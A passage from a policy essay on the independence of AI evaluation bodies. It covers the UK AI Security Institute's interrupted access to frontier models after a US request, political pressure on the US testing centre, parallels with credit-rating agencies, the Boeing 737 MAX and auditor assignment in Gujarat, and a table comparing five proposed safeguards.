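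In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. But Mint took the absence of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was following the White House's request, so there may have been only one refusal. It is also unclear whether Anthropic first withheld the model at the government's request or by its own choice.

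British ministers then lobbied the American government and developers for access, including at the United Nations and at a gathering King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He also said that people who rely on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

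Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two press reports, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter. AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days when the Telegraph reported the reversal. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Politico's report had not mentioned Google. The Indian Express noted that he did not list all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The public therefore cannot tell which models AISI missed or whether it has since received them.

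#### What the interruption shows about voluntary access

A gap of seventeen days can matter a great deal before a release, even though it matters little in a year of research. In that time AISI could have run its hardest hacking test several times. If a developer releases a model during the gap, testing it later can still inform the public but can't prevent the release.

The American request had a defensible purpose, since a government may want to repair its own networks before more people can use a powerful hacking model. But AISI could help with those repairs, and attackers will not wait while the two governments test in turn. The two countries could agree in advance on simultaneous tests and a deadline for any objection.

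This episode is evidence of dependence more than of capture. Proving capture would require evidence that AISI changed its findings to please Washington, and its later reports on OpenAI's models contain none. But voluntary access requires the consent of both the developer and the government that has power over the developer. Britain obtained that consent through diplomacy, so the developer and that government can each ask for something in return next time.

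Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI lacks the power to compel access. A British law could grant that power, but if the White House forbade what the law required, a company would have to choose which to obey. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give companies a reason to argue with Washington, but a company could still leave the British market. Researchers at the University of Oxford estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, so it could not easily replace the American models.

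#### The American centre

CAISI has more serious problems with political control. The Trump administration removed its director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months without a public explanation, and the centre has had only an acting director since. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of security flaws.

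In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Critics fear that officials will alter or bury findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money.

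The silence alone does not prove either view. The centre's published assessments of Chinese open-weight models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, look convenient for American companies, but staff can download those models without permission, while agreements with American developers may restrict what the centre can reveal. The government renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Publishing the terms would let outsiders see whether the agreements or political decisions explain the silence.

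The White House has meanwhile used its influence over the companies. In June it asked OpenAI to limit a release, and Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By August the government was approving which organisations could use certain models. It called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. These cases count against the idea that AI companies control the American government, and fit better with a government whose decisions are hard to predict or challenge and a centre too weak to give it independent advice.

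### Lessons from credit ratings and aircraft

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid the agencies to rate them, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the rating. The official American inquiry found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Poor models and optimism about house prices contributed to the errors, but the agencies also had a commercial reason not to examine the securities too closely.

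Letting a developer choose its auditor causes problems even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer can consult three auditors and publish only the most favorable result, the chance of a wrongful approval rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³). Requiring developers to announce every audit before it begins would make it much harder to hide the unfavorable ones.

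The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of letting a company's employees do a regulator's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised Boeing staff to check much of the plane on its behalf. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the employees who did such work for the FAA reported feeling undue pressure. Boeing gave the FAA incomplete information about MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' command. Two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

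METR's staff inside Anthropic are in a better position than those Boeing employees because METR pays them and can publish most of what they find. They are worse off in that no public authority backs METR, whereas the FAA could demand documents and ground an aircraft. Legal power also needs officials willing to use it, and the FAA did not ground the 737 MAX until after China and the European Union had.

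### Safeguards

These cases suggest five protections for an evaluation body.

- **Access by law.** Developers must provide their most capable models, including those they use only internally, so that an unwelcome report cannot cost the body its next test.
- **Funding by levy.** Developers pay a compulsory charge that the law sets, and neither they nor a single donor can withdraw the money. A levy of 0.1% on a company with $40 billion in revenue would raise $40 million a year, four times the American centre's budget.
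- **Freedom to publish.** The body decides what to release and removes only secrets in categories agreed in advance, such as instructions for an attack. It also states what it tested and what it could not see.
- **Disclosure of interests.** Evaluators publish their donors, fees, shareholdings and recent employers, and staff with a conflict stay out of the test.
- **Assignment by a third party.** A public authority chooses the auditor, so the developer cannot look for a lenient one.

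Good evidence for assigning auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in which some plants had auditors assigned to them at random instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from assignment alone.

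The method would be harder to use for frontier AI because only a few groups can do the work and each has a different specialism. Choosing at random between METR and a biology laboratory, for example, would make no sense. A public authority could still pick the best-qualified group for each test, rotate auditors every few years and pay a second group to repeat a sample of the work.

A levy also needs a public authority to set and spend it. NDTV reported that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called for an industry-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Stockbrokers fund that authority through fees, but a government agency supervises it and must approve its rules. An AI version without such supervision would let the largest companies set their own standards.

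The protections can conflict. A law that guarantees AISI's access would probably give ministers more power over it, and a minister could then decide which findings to release. That risk would be smaller if the law also gave AISI's directors fixed terms and the right to publish. Disclosure takes little effort, but it may put off some experts who value their privacy.

| Safeguard | AISI | METR at Anthropic | Auditors under the White House Accord |
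|---|---|---|---|
| Access by law | No | No, it depends on an agreement | No |
| Funding by levy | No, but taxes pay for it | No, it relies on donations | No |
| Freedom to publish | Partly, since the public cannot see all the terms of its access | Mostly, with redactions in agreed categories | Depends on each contract |
| Disclosure of interests | Partly, since the public cannot check every conflict test by test | Partly, as METR explains some terms of its access | No common standard |
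| Assignment by a third party | The government chose AISI, but a developer can refuse it | No, Anthropic chose METR | No, each company chooses |

AISI is well protected against financial pressure from developers, but not against losing access to their models. Parliament could fix much of this by giving AISI a legal right to test models sold in Britain. The government could also publish a list of every model AISI asked for and whether the developer supplied it, perhaps after a three-month delay. Such a list would have shown how long the interruption in September really lasted.

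METR has unusually good access and freedom at Anthropic, but the company could end the arrangement. The contract could require Anthropic to give several months' notice and a public reason first. METR's terms elsewhere are weaker. OpenAI, for example, had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers should therefore check the terms of each evaluation instead of trusting the evaluator's name.

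The auditors under the Accord have the least protection against capture, because the companies choose them, much as banks once chose their rating agency. Some may still do excellent work, and two of the four groups that OpenAI hired, METR and Apollo Research, have published findings that developers would not have welcomed. But a reader has no general reason to trust one of these audits until the company publishes who chose the auditor, who paid and what the auditor could not examine.
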